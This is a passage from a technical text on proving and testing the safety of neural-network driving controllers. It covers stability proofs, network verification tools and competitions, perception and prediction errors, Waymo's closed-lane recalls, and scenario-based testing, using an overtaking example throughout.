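The method replaces each neuron with a quadratic constraint and searches for a Lyapunov function that decreases for all signals that satisfy these constraints. Similar constraints can describe uncertain parts of the vehicle. The method is conservative because many functions that are not in the network satisfy the same constraints.

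Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, applied this method to a car driving at 28 m/s (about 100 km/h). A network with two layers of 32 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning, steered the car. The analysis accounted for the limit on the steering angle and an unknown actuator error of up to 10 per cent of the command's overall size. It produced a set of starting positions and headings, with their rates of change, from which the car always returns to its reference path. Adding constraints on the slope of each activation function enlarged this set. The network was trained on curves, but the analysis covers only a straight road at a constant speed.

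A Lipschitz bound is a simpler description of the network. It states that the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. Suppose an existing controller reduces the lateral error e to 0.6e per step, and a network adds a correction n(e) that moves the car by 0.5n(e). If n(0) = 0, the error shrinks whenever

0.6 + 0.5L < 1

which means that L must be below 0.8. The bound ignores the direction of the correction and treats a network that steers towards the path like one that steers away from it. It can show that a network does little harm to a stable controller, but not that the network can stabilise the car by itself.

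Some methods include the proof in training. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, train a steering network to imitate a model predictive controller, with a penalty that rises steeply as the stability proof comes close to failing. If an update breaks the proof, they replace the network with the nearest one for which the proof holds. They tried the method on a small-scale car, but the theorem assumes a linear vehicle model without random disturbances. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) also trains the controller together with its certificate, which covers a set of model errors.

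Stability concerns only the car's return to a reference path, so a stable controller can still cause a collision. If the planned path overtakes with only 100 m of clear road, the controller will follow it accurately into the oncoming car. A stable loop can also overshoot. An error of 0.5 m might grow to 0.9 m before it shrinks, and with only 0.75 m of room on each side, the car would leave its lane. A controller can combine a Lyapunov condition with a barrier condition, and when it cannot satisfy both, *Physical AI* prioritises safety over returning to the path.

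## Proving bounds on the neural network itself

A stability proof covers only the vehicle's return to a reference path, not what else the network might command. Neural network verification uses the trained weights to calculate bounds on the network's commands that hold for every input in a chosen set, including inputs that nobody has tested.

Open-loop verification determines what the network can output over a set of inputs. For example, it can check whether the network ever pulls out when an oncoming car is less than 200 m away. Closed-loop verification determines where the car can go when each command changes the car's state and the new state becomes the network's next input. It builds on open-loop methods because it needs a bound on the network's output at every step.

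### Bounds for a small network

Many networks use the activation function relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and sets the car's acceleration in m/s²:

a = 2·relu(x₁ − x₂) − relu(x₁ + x₂)

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its relu lies between 0 and 1. The sum lies between 0 and 2, and so does its relu. The acceleration is therefore at least 2 × 0 − 2 = −2 and at most 2 × 1 − 0 = 2.

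The true range is −2 to 1. The interval method combines a difference of 1 with a sum of 0, which cannot occur together. The difference is 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the sum is then also 1.

Such a bound can be too wide but never too narrow. Here it proves that the network's output never exceeds 2.5 m/s², but it cannot prove a limit of 1.5 m/s², even though the output stays within that limit too. A failed proof is therefore not evidence that the network is unsafe.

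Linear relaxation keeps track of how the two terms depend on the same inputs. It encloses each relu between two straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) is never above (z + 1)/2 and never below 0. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so its relu is simply x₁ + x₂. This gives

a ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1) − (x₁ + x₂) = 1 − 2x₂ ≤ 1

a ≥ 0 − (x₁ + x₂) ≥ −2

The bounds are exact here, but only because the lines were chosen well. The line z is also a valid lower bound for relu(z), and using it gives −3, which is worse than the interval method's result. In a deep network, the gap between the lines and the relu widens the ranges in every later layer, so the final bounds are usually loose.

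Splitting the input set also tightens the bounds. With four squares of side 0.5, the interval method gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the acceleration, and with 16 squares of side 0.25 it gives 1.25. The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Splitting the range of each of the 29 inputs of the highway policy described in the first section in half would produce about 540 million boxes.

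### Exact answers and their cost

An exact method can instead split the problem into cases by whether each neuron is active. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the small network computes x₁ − 3x₂, and otherwise it computes −(x₁ + x₂). Both cases are linear, so a standard solver finds the exact bounds on the output in each.

Each ReLU that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases, and a network with 300 could require about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case.

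In practice, many relus stay on or off over the whole input set, like relu(x₁ + x₂) above. The method of Katz and colleagues splits a relu only when necessary. They used it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 relus, and outputs advice on whether to turn. They proved, for example, that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. A similar property for the running example would be that the network never outputs a decision to pull out when the clear road is too short.

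Most leading tools now use branch and bound. They calculate a bound on the network's output by linear relaxation. If the bound is inconclusive, they split the input region or a neuron's range into parts and repeat the calculation on each part. They also search for a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no answer within the time limit.

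### The size of networks that tools can verify

The yearly competition for these tools grew from eight teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025 to eleven teams and 30 sets in 2026, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues' *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. A two-person team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

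The table shows the winner's results on six sets of problems.

| Task | Network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 relus, 5 inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Small controller | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| Object detection | Reduced YOLO, 52 × 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |
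| Image classification (VGG16) | 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classification (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The tools have improved considerably on the ACAS Xu problems. Some originally took days or never finished, but in 2026 three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 s per problem.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The VGG16 network is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet the winner solved all the VGG16 problems, some of which allow only one pixel to change. The transformer problems allow every colour value to change by 1/255, and the designers of these problems removed the cases that a basic method could prove easily. Attention layers also contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines.

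The transformers in this test have two or three layers, and driving models are far larger. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* describes a recent driving model built around three transformers.

This 2026 paper describes a model that uses 36 transformer blocks to generate steering and acceleration. No competition problem uses a comparable model.

The tools also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that set contains almost no known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. Rounding is another source of error, because most proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact. In the cruise control set, the winner proved 34 of the 50 properties while two other tools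 each reported counterexamples to 17, so at least one property was reported as both proved and violated. This is probably because the rules accept counterexamples that miss the output condition by up to 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that others can check.

### Steering in fog

An end-to-end steering network takes in thousands of pixel values. If each can vary independently, the input set consists mostly of images that no camera would record. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, instead describe bad weather with a single number. They rendered the view from each point on a simulated route in clear weather and in fog, and blended the two images:

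image(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear)

Here s runs from 0 to 1. The team divided this range into 16 parts and used linear relaxation to bound the steering in each part. They did the same for night and low sun.

The team compared the bound with a limit of 0.84° on the average steering error along the route. They chose this limit because, at the simulated speed of 8.9 m/s, a steady error of that size would use up the 0.67 m of room on either side of the car in 1.85 s. The limit is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at the 25 m/s of the running example it would be only about 0.11°.

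The four networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs, and each bound took a few minutes to compute on one graphics processor. In ten of twelve comparisons, the verdict matched the network's behaviour in the simulator, and no network that passed the check left its lane. In the other two, the network kept its lane but the bound exceeded the limit. The verification allowed the weather to change from one point on the route to the next, which is a harsher condition than in any of the simulated drives.

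Two of the ten matches are less convincing. A network trained only in clear weather left its lane in full fog and in low sun, although its calculated error at full strength was only 69 and 37 per cent of the limit, respectively. The error exceeded the limit only at intermediate strengths, at which the car was not driven. Ghalan and colleagues see this as a sign that verification can find failures between test conditions, but this does not explain why the car failed at full strength. The calculation also covers only camera positions along the route, not the views after the car has drifted off it.

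### Network and car in a loop

Closed-loop verification calculates reachable sets for the vehicle that the network controls, as the check against other traffic does for that traffic. It starts with a set of possible states and bounds the network's output over that set. It then uses the vehicle model to calculate the set of all states that could follow, and repeats this for each control step. The proof succeeds if none of these sets contains an unsafe state.

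Any overestimate in one set enlarges the next. Suppose the car is up to 0.2 m from the centre of its lane, and at each step the network corrects 40 per cent of the error, leaving 60 per cent. A method that bounds the correction separately establishes only that it lies between −0.08 m and 0.08 m. The method must allow for a correction in the wrong direction, so its bound on the error grows to 0.28 m after one step. Linear bounds preserve the link between error and correction. The last column assumes that these bounds are accurate to 0.01 m.

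| Step | Largest real error | Separate intervals | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| 1 | 0.12 m | 0.28 m | 0.13 m |
| 2 | 0.07 m | 0.39 m | 0.09 m |
| 3 | 0.04 m | 0.55 m | 0.06 m |
| 4 | 0.03 m | 0.77 m | 0.05 m |

After four steps, the separate intervals exceed the 0.75 m of room in the lane, so the proof fails even though the controller works well. Modern tools therefore carry linear or polynomial descriptions from step to step. *Verification in the Loop* (2021), for example, replaces the network with a polynomial and treats the approximation error as a disturbance.

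*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for neural control systems. Its adaptive cruise control problem uses a network with five layers of 20 neurons. The ego vehicle starts at about 30 m/s, between 79 and 100 m behind a car travelling at about 32 m/s. The car ahead then slows, with a commanded deceleration of 2 m/s². Competing tools must prove that for 5 s, or 50 control steps, the gap stays above 10 m plus the distance the ego vehicle would travel in 1.4 s at its current speed.

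All four tools succeeded. Three took between 0.5 and 3.2 s, and the fourth took 0.12 s on an easier-to-model version in which the network updates its command continuously. The proof covers only gentle braking, and the car ahead is still travelling at about 23 m/s when the proof ends. The overtake in the running example lasts 12 s and involves two other vehicles.

The competition's networks have at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. The 2026 competition reused the twelve problems from 2025, and the tools solved essentially the same ones, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some. Problems with frequent control steps remain difficult. In one, the network must balance a pole on a cart for 10 s with a new command every 0.02 s, and the only reported proof covers a reduced set of starting states.

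An invariant set removes the time limit and makes verification an open-loop problem again. The task is to prove that, from every state in the set, the network's command keeps the car inside it. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* provides such a set for driving in a single lane with varying reaction times and braking forces. The work also found many counterexamples that pointed to faults in the training simulator.

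The same approach can check a learned safety certificate, such as a learned barrier. The 2026 network competition included 12 certificate networks for systems with two to six state variables. The best tools proved six of them correct and found counterexamples for the other six. Tools can therefore verify small learned barriers, but the systems in the competition are much simpler than traffic.

### A verified racing car on a real track

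In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified neural network controllers for a 1/10-scale racing car and then tested them on the real car. Each network received lidar distances and steered the car around a right-angled corner in a hallway at up to 2.4 m/s. The safety property required the car, starting anywhere in a 20 cm wide strip, to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 s.

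The networks had two layers of 64 or 128 neurons. The team divided the starting strip into slices of 0.5 cm or less and checked each separately. With 21 lidar rays, the tool verified seven of twelve controllers and averaged 1 to 2.4 hours per slice. With 41 rays, a slice took 3.3 hours, and two of the 100 slices did not finish within a day. Verification failed with 61 rays, far fewer than the 1,081 that the car's lidar can produce.

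Analysing the network took only about a tenth of the computing time. Most of the rest went to analysing the car and its lidar, because a small change in the car's position can make a lidar ray hit a different wall, and the tool has to follow each possibility. A faster method for the network alone would therefore have saved little time.

Each of the twelve controllers with 21 rays then drove the real hallway ten times, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then with them exposed. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

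| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Reflections caused many of the crashes. When a ray bounced off a shiny surface, the lidar registered open space where there was a wall, and the model used in the proof did not include such reflections. One verified controller crashed in all ten runs with the shiny surfaces exposed, and another crashed in eight.

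Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the hallway resembles the model. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because the unverified controllers did about as well when the surfaces were covered. The training algorithm made a larger difference. With the surfaces exposed, controllers trained with TD3 were safe in 54 of 60 runs, compared with 22 of 60 for those trained with DDPG, an older algorithm.

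### Training for easier proofs

Networks of the same size can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. One problem in the control competition uses two networks, each with two layers of 64 neurons, to steer a simple robot around an obstacle. Engineers trained the first in the usual way, on individual states, and the second on sets of states. The tool CORA verified the first in 412 s and the second in 2.3 s, while JuliaReach could verify only the second.

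Set-based training passes a set of inputs through the network at each update, so the weights adjust to the whole set. Adversarial training uses individual inputs chosen to cause errors. According to *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adversarial training improved controllers only against the attack used in training, while set-based training made them verifiable for large sets of disturbances.

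Simpler measures also help. Ivanov and colleagues penalised large steering commands to get smoother controllers. Ghalan and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a larger one and verified only the small ones. They also found that, for the same number of neurons, a deeper network had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide, so they used larger layers rather than more of them.

Training a network to make its behaviour easier to prove can reduce its performance. The 2026 network competition included image classifiers trained to tolerate small changes in every colour value. For changes of up to 2/255, one network classified 83.5 per cent of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the result robust for 66.0 per cent. For changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

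### When to verify the network

For a large driving model, a safety layer is more practical because retraining the model invalidates a proof about the network but not the safety layer's proof. However, a verified network needs no extra computation on the road and no fallback controller for the property the proof covers.

Verification is most useful for small networks with a few meaningful inputs, such as a cruise controller or a network that decides only when to pull out. It also suits learned parts of the safety layer, such as a barrier or value function, because these can be much smaller than the driving model and an error in one could disable the protection for everything else.

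The two methods can also work together. If engineers prove that a network always brakes hard enough in some region of states, the safety layer never has to increase the braking there. Where the proof fails, engineers can add any counterexample to the training data, and the safety layer can cover the states that remain unproved.

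## Errors in perception and prediction

A verified network or a proved safety layer acts on the positions and speeds that the perception system reports, and its proof assumes they are correct. Faulty lidar readings caused some of Ivanov and colleagues' verified racing cars to crash. Safety layers for traffic also depend on a prediction of where other drivers will go.

### How a wrong speed passes through the checks

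Suppose the ego vehicle measures the oncoming car's speed as 22.5 m/s when it is 25 m/s, an error of 10 per cent. It then predicts that the oncoming car will cover 270 m during the 12 s overtake, but the car covers 300 m, leaving 30 m less clear road than predicted. The same error shortens other distances, as does a measured truck speed that is 10 per cent too high.

| Error | Distance checked | With the error | Correct |
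|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car 10% too slow | Clear road for the whole overtake | 570 m | 600 m |
| Oncoming car 10% too slow | Clear road to abort after gaining 20 m | 178 m | 190 m |
| Oncoming car 10% too slow | RSS distance to the oncoming car | 178 m | 195 m |
| Truck 10% too fast | RSS gap behind the truck | 67 m | 72 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the oncoming car's share of the RSS distance falls by 17 per cent. The safety layer cannot detect the error because the measured values pass its test.

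Errors in estimated speed often come from errors in estimated distance. A camera can estimate distance from how wide a car appears. If an oncoming car is 20 pixels wide at 250 m, an error of one pixel changes the estimate by about 13 m. A speed calculated from two such distances, measured 1 s apart, could be wrong by up to 26 m/s, which is more than the car's actual speed. Averaging over more images reduces the error but takes time, and the two cars get 50 m closer every second. Radar largely avoids this problem because it measures speed directly, from the change in frequency of the reflected signal.

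### Missed and late detections

If the perception system misses a car, the safety guarantee no longer holds, because the safety layer has no RSS distance, predicted set or barrier constraint for that car.

A late detection can be almost as bad. At ten decisions a second, the ego vehicle needs up to 227 m of clear road to finish or abort the manoeuvre. A camera range of 250 m leaves 23 m to spare, which the two cars together cover in less than half a second.

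Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, estimate how such failures contribute to accidents. Their model divides a drive into eight states, according to whether the vehicle is at a junction, whether it is travelling faster than 15 m/s and whether a hazard requires it to brake. The vehicle may detect a hazard in time, detect it late or overlook it. An overlooked hazard can resolve itself, for example if the car ahead speeds up, and a detected one can still end in a crash. The team used recordings of human driving at up to 80 km/h to estimate how often vehicles move between the states. The recordings included 2,870 changes from fast driving to fast braking between junctions.

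In fast driving between junctions, a hazard stays overlooked for 0.8 s on average (a transition rate of 4,500 per hour) before the vehicle either detects it or has an accident. In the running example, the cars get 40 m closer in that time but have only 23 m to spare. The rate comes from the team's earlier work rather than from rural overtakes, so it indicates only the scale of the problem.

Popov and colleagues put the accident rate of an average human driver in Germany at below one per 100,000 hours. Suppose an automated car made one overtake an hour in which failing to detect the oncoming car would cause a crash. To match the human rate, it could fail to detect the car in no more than one such overtake in 100,000, even if it had no other accidents.

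Repeated images help a detector less than they would if its misses were independent, because low sun or a dark background in one image usually affects the next one too. If the misses were independent, a detector that missed a car in one image out of ten would miss it in five images in a row only once in 100,000 cases.

### Adding error bounds to the predicted sets

The most direct way to handle measurement errors is to include them in the calculation. Suppose the measured distance to the oncoming car may be wrong by up to 5 m and its measured speed by up to 2.5 m/s. After t seconds, the car could be 5 + 2.5t metres closer than predicted, so the safety layer enlarges the predicted set by that amount.

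If the oncoming car holds its speed, this raises the maximum length of clear road the ego vehicle needs during the overtake from 222 m to 241 m. If the layer also allows for the oncoming car accelerating at 2 m/s² up to 30 m/s, the maximum rises from 244 m to 253 m. A camera range of 250 m is then too short, so the ego vehicle has to stay behind the truck even when its measurements are accurate.

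Such bounds are harder to justify than bounds on wind or tyre force, because no physical law limits how wrong a neural network's detection can be. They also apply only to vehicles that the system has detected.

### Traffic hidden behind the truck

The ego vehicle's position affects how much of the oncoming lane the truck hides. Suppose the road is straight, the truck is 2.5 m wide and the ego vehicle's sensor is 20 m behind it. If the ego vehicle is in the centre of its lane, the truck completely hides any oncoming car more than 72 m away. Moving to the left edge of the lane increases this distance to 150 m, and dropping back to 40 m behind the truck as well increases it to 300 m. However, starting the pass from 40 m instead of 20 m behind the truck increases the time needed from 12 s to 16 s and the clear road needed from 600 m to 800 m.

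The safety layer assumes that there is traffic in the areas that remain hidden. It places an imaginary car at the nearest hidden point of the oncoming lane, gives it the highest speed the assumptions allow, and checks the plan against it as if the car were real.

To allow for an unseen car approaching at 30 m/s, the ego vehicle needs up to 250 m of clear road, plus 5.5 m for the tenth of a second between decisions. The camera's 250 m range was just sufficient for a visible car at 25 m/s, but it is too short when the road looks empty. Where a bend limits the view to 150 m, the ego vehicle would have to abandon the pass before gaining 4 m on the truck.

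The layer can be less cautious if it keeps track of areas that were recently empty. Suppose the ego vehicle saw 300 m of empty road before a bend blocked its view. One second later, the ego vehicle has driven 25 m and a hidden car can have driven at most 30 m towards it, so the nearest possible car is 245 m away. This calculation is reliable only if the road was correctly observed to be empty.

### Independent sensors and input monitors

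A second sensor can detect a car that the first one misses. If a camera and a radar each miss an oncoming car in one overtake out of 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss it in one overtake out of a million. But if something such as a vehicle in front blocks both sensors in one overtake out of 10,000, they both miss the car about a hundred times as often. Sensors that work on different principles share fewer weaknesses, which is the main reason to combine them.

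A second sensor requires extra hardware and causes more false alarms. To benefit from it, the ego vehicle has to react when either sensor reports a car. If each sensor independently reports a car that does not exist in one overtake out of 50, the ego vehicle needlessly abandons or refuses nearly 4 per cent of overtakes. Reacting only when both sensors agree would reduce false alarms to one in 2,500 overtakes, but the pair would then miss about twice as many real cars as one sensor alone.

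An input monitor checks for situations where the perception network is likely to be unreliable. It may score an image by comparing it with the training data, or by running several networks and measuring how much their outputs differ. When the score passes a threshold, the vehicle slows down or switches to a fallback controller.

Even a low rate of false alarms is a nuisance. At ten images a second, a 12-second overtake involves 120 images. If the monitor wrongly rejects one image in 1,000 and the errors are independent, it raises a false alarm in 11 per cent of overtakes. Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces this but delays the response. Checking for unfamiliar images also doesn't catch every detection error, since a network can miss a car in a familiar scene.

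A monitor is most useful before the ego vehicle pulls out. Once the ego vehicle has gained 45 m on the truck, there is no simple response to an alarm. Finishing the overtake and aborting it both require a reliable estimate of the clear road, and the alarm means that estimate may be wrong.

### Conformal prediction for other drivers

Even with perfect perception, the ego vehicle has to predict what other drivers will do. Conformal prediction can provide a region that contains the other vehicle with a chosen probability and is smaller than a reachable set. Engineers also use conformal prediction to bound errors in the vehicle model.

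Suppose a network forecasts the position of an oncoming car 6 s ahead. Engineers take 99 recorded drives that the network has not trained on, and measure how far each forecast was from the car's true position. These distances are the calibration errors. For n errors and a permitted miss rate α, Ma and colleagues give a rule that amounts to taking the error with rank

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

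For 95 per cent coverage and 99 errors, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error. If the new drive is exchangeable with the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so the chance that it is among the lowest 95 is at least 95 per cent. This holds however poor the network is, although a poor network produces a larger region.

If the 95th smallest error is 12 m, the region predicted to contain the oncoming car covers about 29 m of road, including the car's length. The reachable set after 6 s covers 140 m. The smaller region would allow many more overtakes, but the car would be outside it in up to one drive in 20.

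The ego vehicle needs a forecast for the whole overtake, for example one position per second for 12 s. If the region at each step has 95 per cent coverage, misses could occur at different steps in different drives, so the whole forecast could fail far more often than once in 20. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 per cent evenly among the steps, which gives each a miss rate of 0.05/12, or one in 240. The rank k can't exceed the number of recorded errors, so this miss rate requires at least 239 drives. With exactly 239, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded at that step.

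| Coverage | Drives needed for one step | Drives needed for 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 239 |
| 99% | 99 | 1,199 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 11,999 |

Ma and colleagues score a whole trajectory by its largest weighted error, so bounding the score needs only as many recorded drives as bounding the error at a single step. With equal weights, the large errors at 12 s would also determine the region at 1 s, so earlier steps usually need larger weights. An optimiser chooses the weights that minimise the bound on the score. It should use different recordings from those that set the final bound, or that bound could be too small.

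The coverage is an average over all drives. If 4 per cent of oncoming drivers speed and all of them leave the predicted region, the method can still achieve 95 per cent coverage, even though these drivers are the most dangerous to meet during an overtake.

### Drivers who react to the ego vehicle

The main objection to conformal prediction in traffic is that other drivers react to the ego vehicle. Suppose engineers calibrate the forecasts on drives in which the ego vehicle seldom overtakes. The resulting prediction regions are small, so the planner begins to overtake more often and with less room. Some truck drivers speed up when the ego vehicle is beside them, and some oncoming drivers brake. The calibration errors no longer represent the errors the forecasts now make, so the coverage guarantee fails.

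Engineers can recalibrate on drives with the new planner. But the new regions change the planner's behaviour again, so engineers may have to repeat the process, and they need a safe way to collect each set of drives. Small changes to the planner make this easier.

Another approach is to allow for a limited change in behaviour. If the probability of any set of errors changes by at most 3 percentage points between calibration and use, 98 per cent coverage in calibration ensures at least 95 per cent on the road. The calibration data alone cannot justify the 3-point limit, so it needs other evidence.

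The vehicle can also adjust the region as it drives. For example, it could lower the permitted miss rate by 0.95 percentage points each time a driver leaves the region and raise it by 0.05 points each time one stays inside. The two changes balance when one forecast in 20 fails, so the long-run miss rate approaches 5 per cent even if drivers change their behaviour. This does not limit the risk in any single overtake, and the first miss may cause a crash.

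For an overtake, the most convincing approach is to plan with the conformal region and keep a reachable set for the final safety check. The reachable set remains valid even if the recordings are unrepresentative, as long as drivers stay within the limits used to compute it. The ego vehicle then gives up some overtakes that the smaller conformal region would have permitted.

### Waymo cars in closed lanes

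A vehicle can also fail without coming close to a collision. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November 2026. In a separate incident in San Francisco, another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The company says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

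*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The recall appears to cover Waymo's entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, three days before the last three incidents.

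A proof that the car will not collide does not address this failure. Suppose that a closed lane is empty for the next 300 m and the cones along its edge are 30 m apart, so a car can steer between two of them without touching either. The plan keeps all RSS distances safe, overlaps no predicted set and keeps every barrier function positive. The safety layer therefore approves the plan, and the car enters the closed lane without a collision, as the proof guarantees.

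The danger lies in what may be further inside the closure. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's reason for the ban: repeated entry into zones with construction workers, vehicles and equipment. Reachable sets for ordinary traffic assume that vehicles stay in their lanes and do not reverse. Construction vehicles may leave their lanes or reverse, and workers on foot can step out from behind them. The car's collision checks are therefore no longer valid once it enters the closure.

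Better perception would solve only part of the problem, because a system that recognises every cone can still make the wrong choice if it ranks hazards wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes two sets of incidents from that spring. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said that in the May incidents the system had wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

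Waymo's June update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that enters one. Even before the autumn incidents, Koopman questioned in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* how Waymo had validated its earlier fixes. The three entries after the 6 November update strengthen that criticism.

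The same gap exists for other instructions and hazards on the road. Waymo's second November recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), the head of the regulator wrote to the industry in July about driverless vehicles that had failed to respond to flares, smoke, flashing lights and traffic cones.

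A safety layer could treat a closed lane as if it were walled off. The proof would then rule out entry into the lane, provided the vehicle recognises the closure. The vehicle would miss fewer closures if it treated a lane as closed whenever it was unsure, but it would also make unnecessary lane changes and stops. Rivers reports that Waymo had no final fix at the end of November and had taken its cars off freeways as a temporary remedy. This removes freeways from the operational design domain, although Waymo continues to test there with specialists behind the wheel.

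## Scenario-based verification and failure rates

The proofs in the earlier sections cover single components under listed assumptions, so developers also have to test the complete vehicle. In scenario-based testing, they put the vehicle, or a simulation of it, into selected traffic situations and check how it behaves. Some tests are designed to find situations where the vehicle fails, and others to estimate how often it would fail on the road.

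### From a described situation to a single test

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) distinguishes three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as "the ego vehicle overtakes a truck on a straight two-way road while a car approaches". A logical scenario gives each important quantity a range. A concrete scenario takes one value from each range, and only a concrete scenario can be run as a test.

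| Parameter | Range in the logical scenario | Value in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Truck speed | 15–22 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Truck acceleration during the pass | 0–2 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| Speed of the oncoming car | 15–35 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Clear road when the ego vehicle pulls out | 200–1,200 m | 600 m |
| Braking the road surface allows | 2–8 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Error in the oncoming car's measured speed | −10 to +10% | 0% |

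*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) points out that a test case also needs pass and fail criteria. The simplest is that the vehicles do not touch. A stricter criterion could require the ego vehicle to be back in its lane 2 s before the two cars meet. The running example would then fail, because it needs 700 m of clear road to leave that margin. An RSS distance can also serve as the criterion.

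*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates concrete scenarios that specify whole trajectories from those that specify only attributes, such as a starting speed. If an overtaking test fixes the oncoming car's whole trajectory, its driver cannot brake in response to the ego vehicle. If the test fixes only the starting speed, a driver model has to supply the reaction, and the result depends on that model.

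The obvious way to cover a logical scenario is to test every combination of parameter values on a grid. Suppose each parameter takes ten values and a computer simulates the 12 s overtake in 1.2 s.

| Parameters | Combinations | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 20 minutes |
| 6 | 1 million | 14 days |
| 8 | 100 million | 3.8 years |
| 10 | 10 billion | 380 years |

Even a simple situation produces a large grid of test cases. Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues (2022), in *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification*, describe a pedestrian crossing with five parameters: two starting positions, the pedestrian's speed and acceleration, and the weather. They estimate about 250,000 combinations by assuming twelve values for each parameter, but the numbers of values they list multiply to 100,000. A grid can also miss failures between its points. If it includes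 clear road lengths of 600 m and 700 m but none in between, it will miss a fault that occurs only between 610 and 690 m.

Pairwise combinatorial testing reduces the number of runs by covering every pair of parameter values instead of every full combination. Ten parameters with ten values each need at least 100 tests instead of 10 billion. The method relies on most failures involving few parameters, and Karunakaran and colleagues cite a study which found that the majority of known failures involved six or fewer. But covering pairs may not be enough for an overtake. A crash might require a fast oncoming car, an accelerating truck and a short clear road, and pairwise testing does not guarantee that any test combines all three.

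### Searching for failures

Falsification is the search for a scenario in which the vehicle breaks a stated rule. The search is much more efficient if each run returns a score for how close the vehicle came to breaking the rule. For a rule such as "always stay more than 1 m from other road users", the score is the smallest distance during the run minus 1 m. A negative score means the vehicle broke the rule.

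Consider a controller that completes every overtake at 25 m/s and never aborts. Let L be the clear road when it pulls out, u the truck's speed and w the oncoming car's speed. The distance left between the two cars when the ego vehicle returns to its lane is

score = L − (25 + w) × 60/(25 − u)

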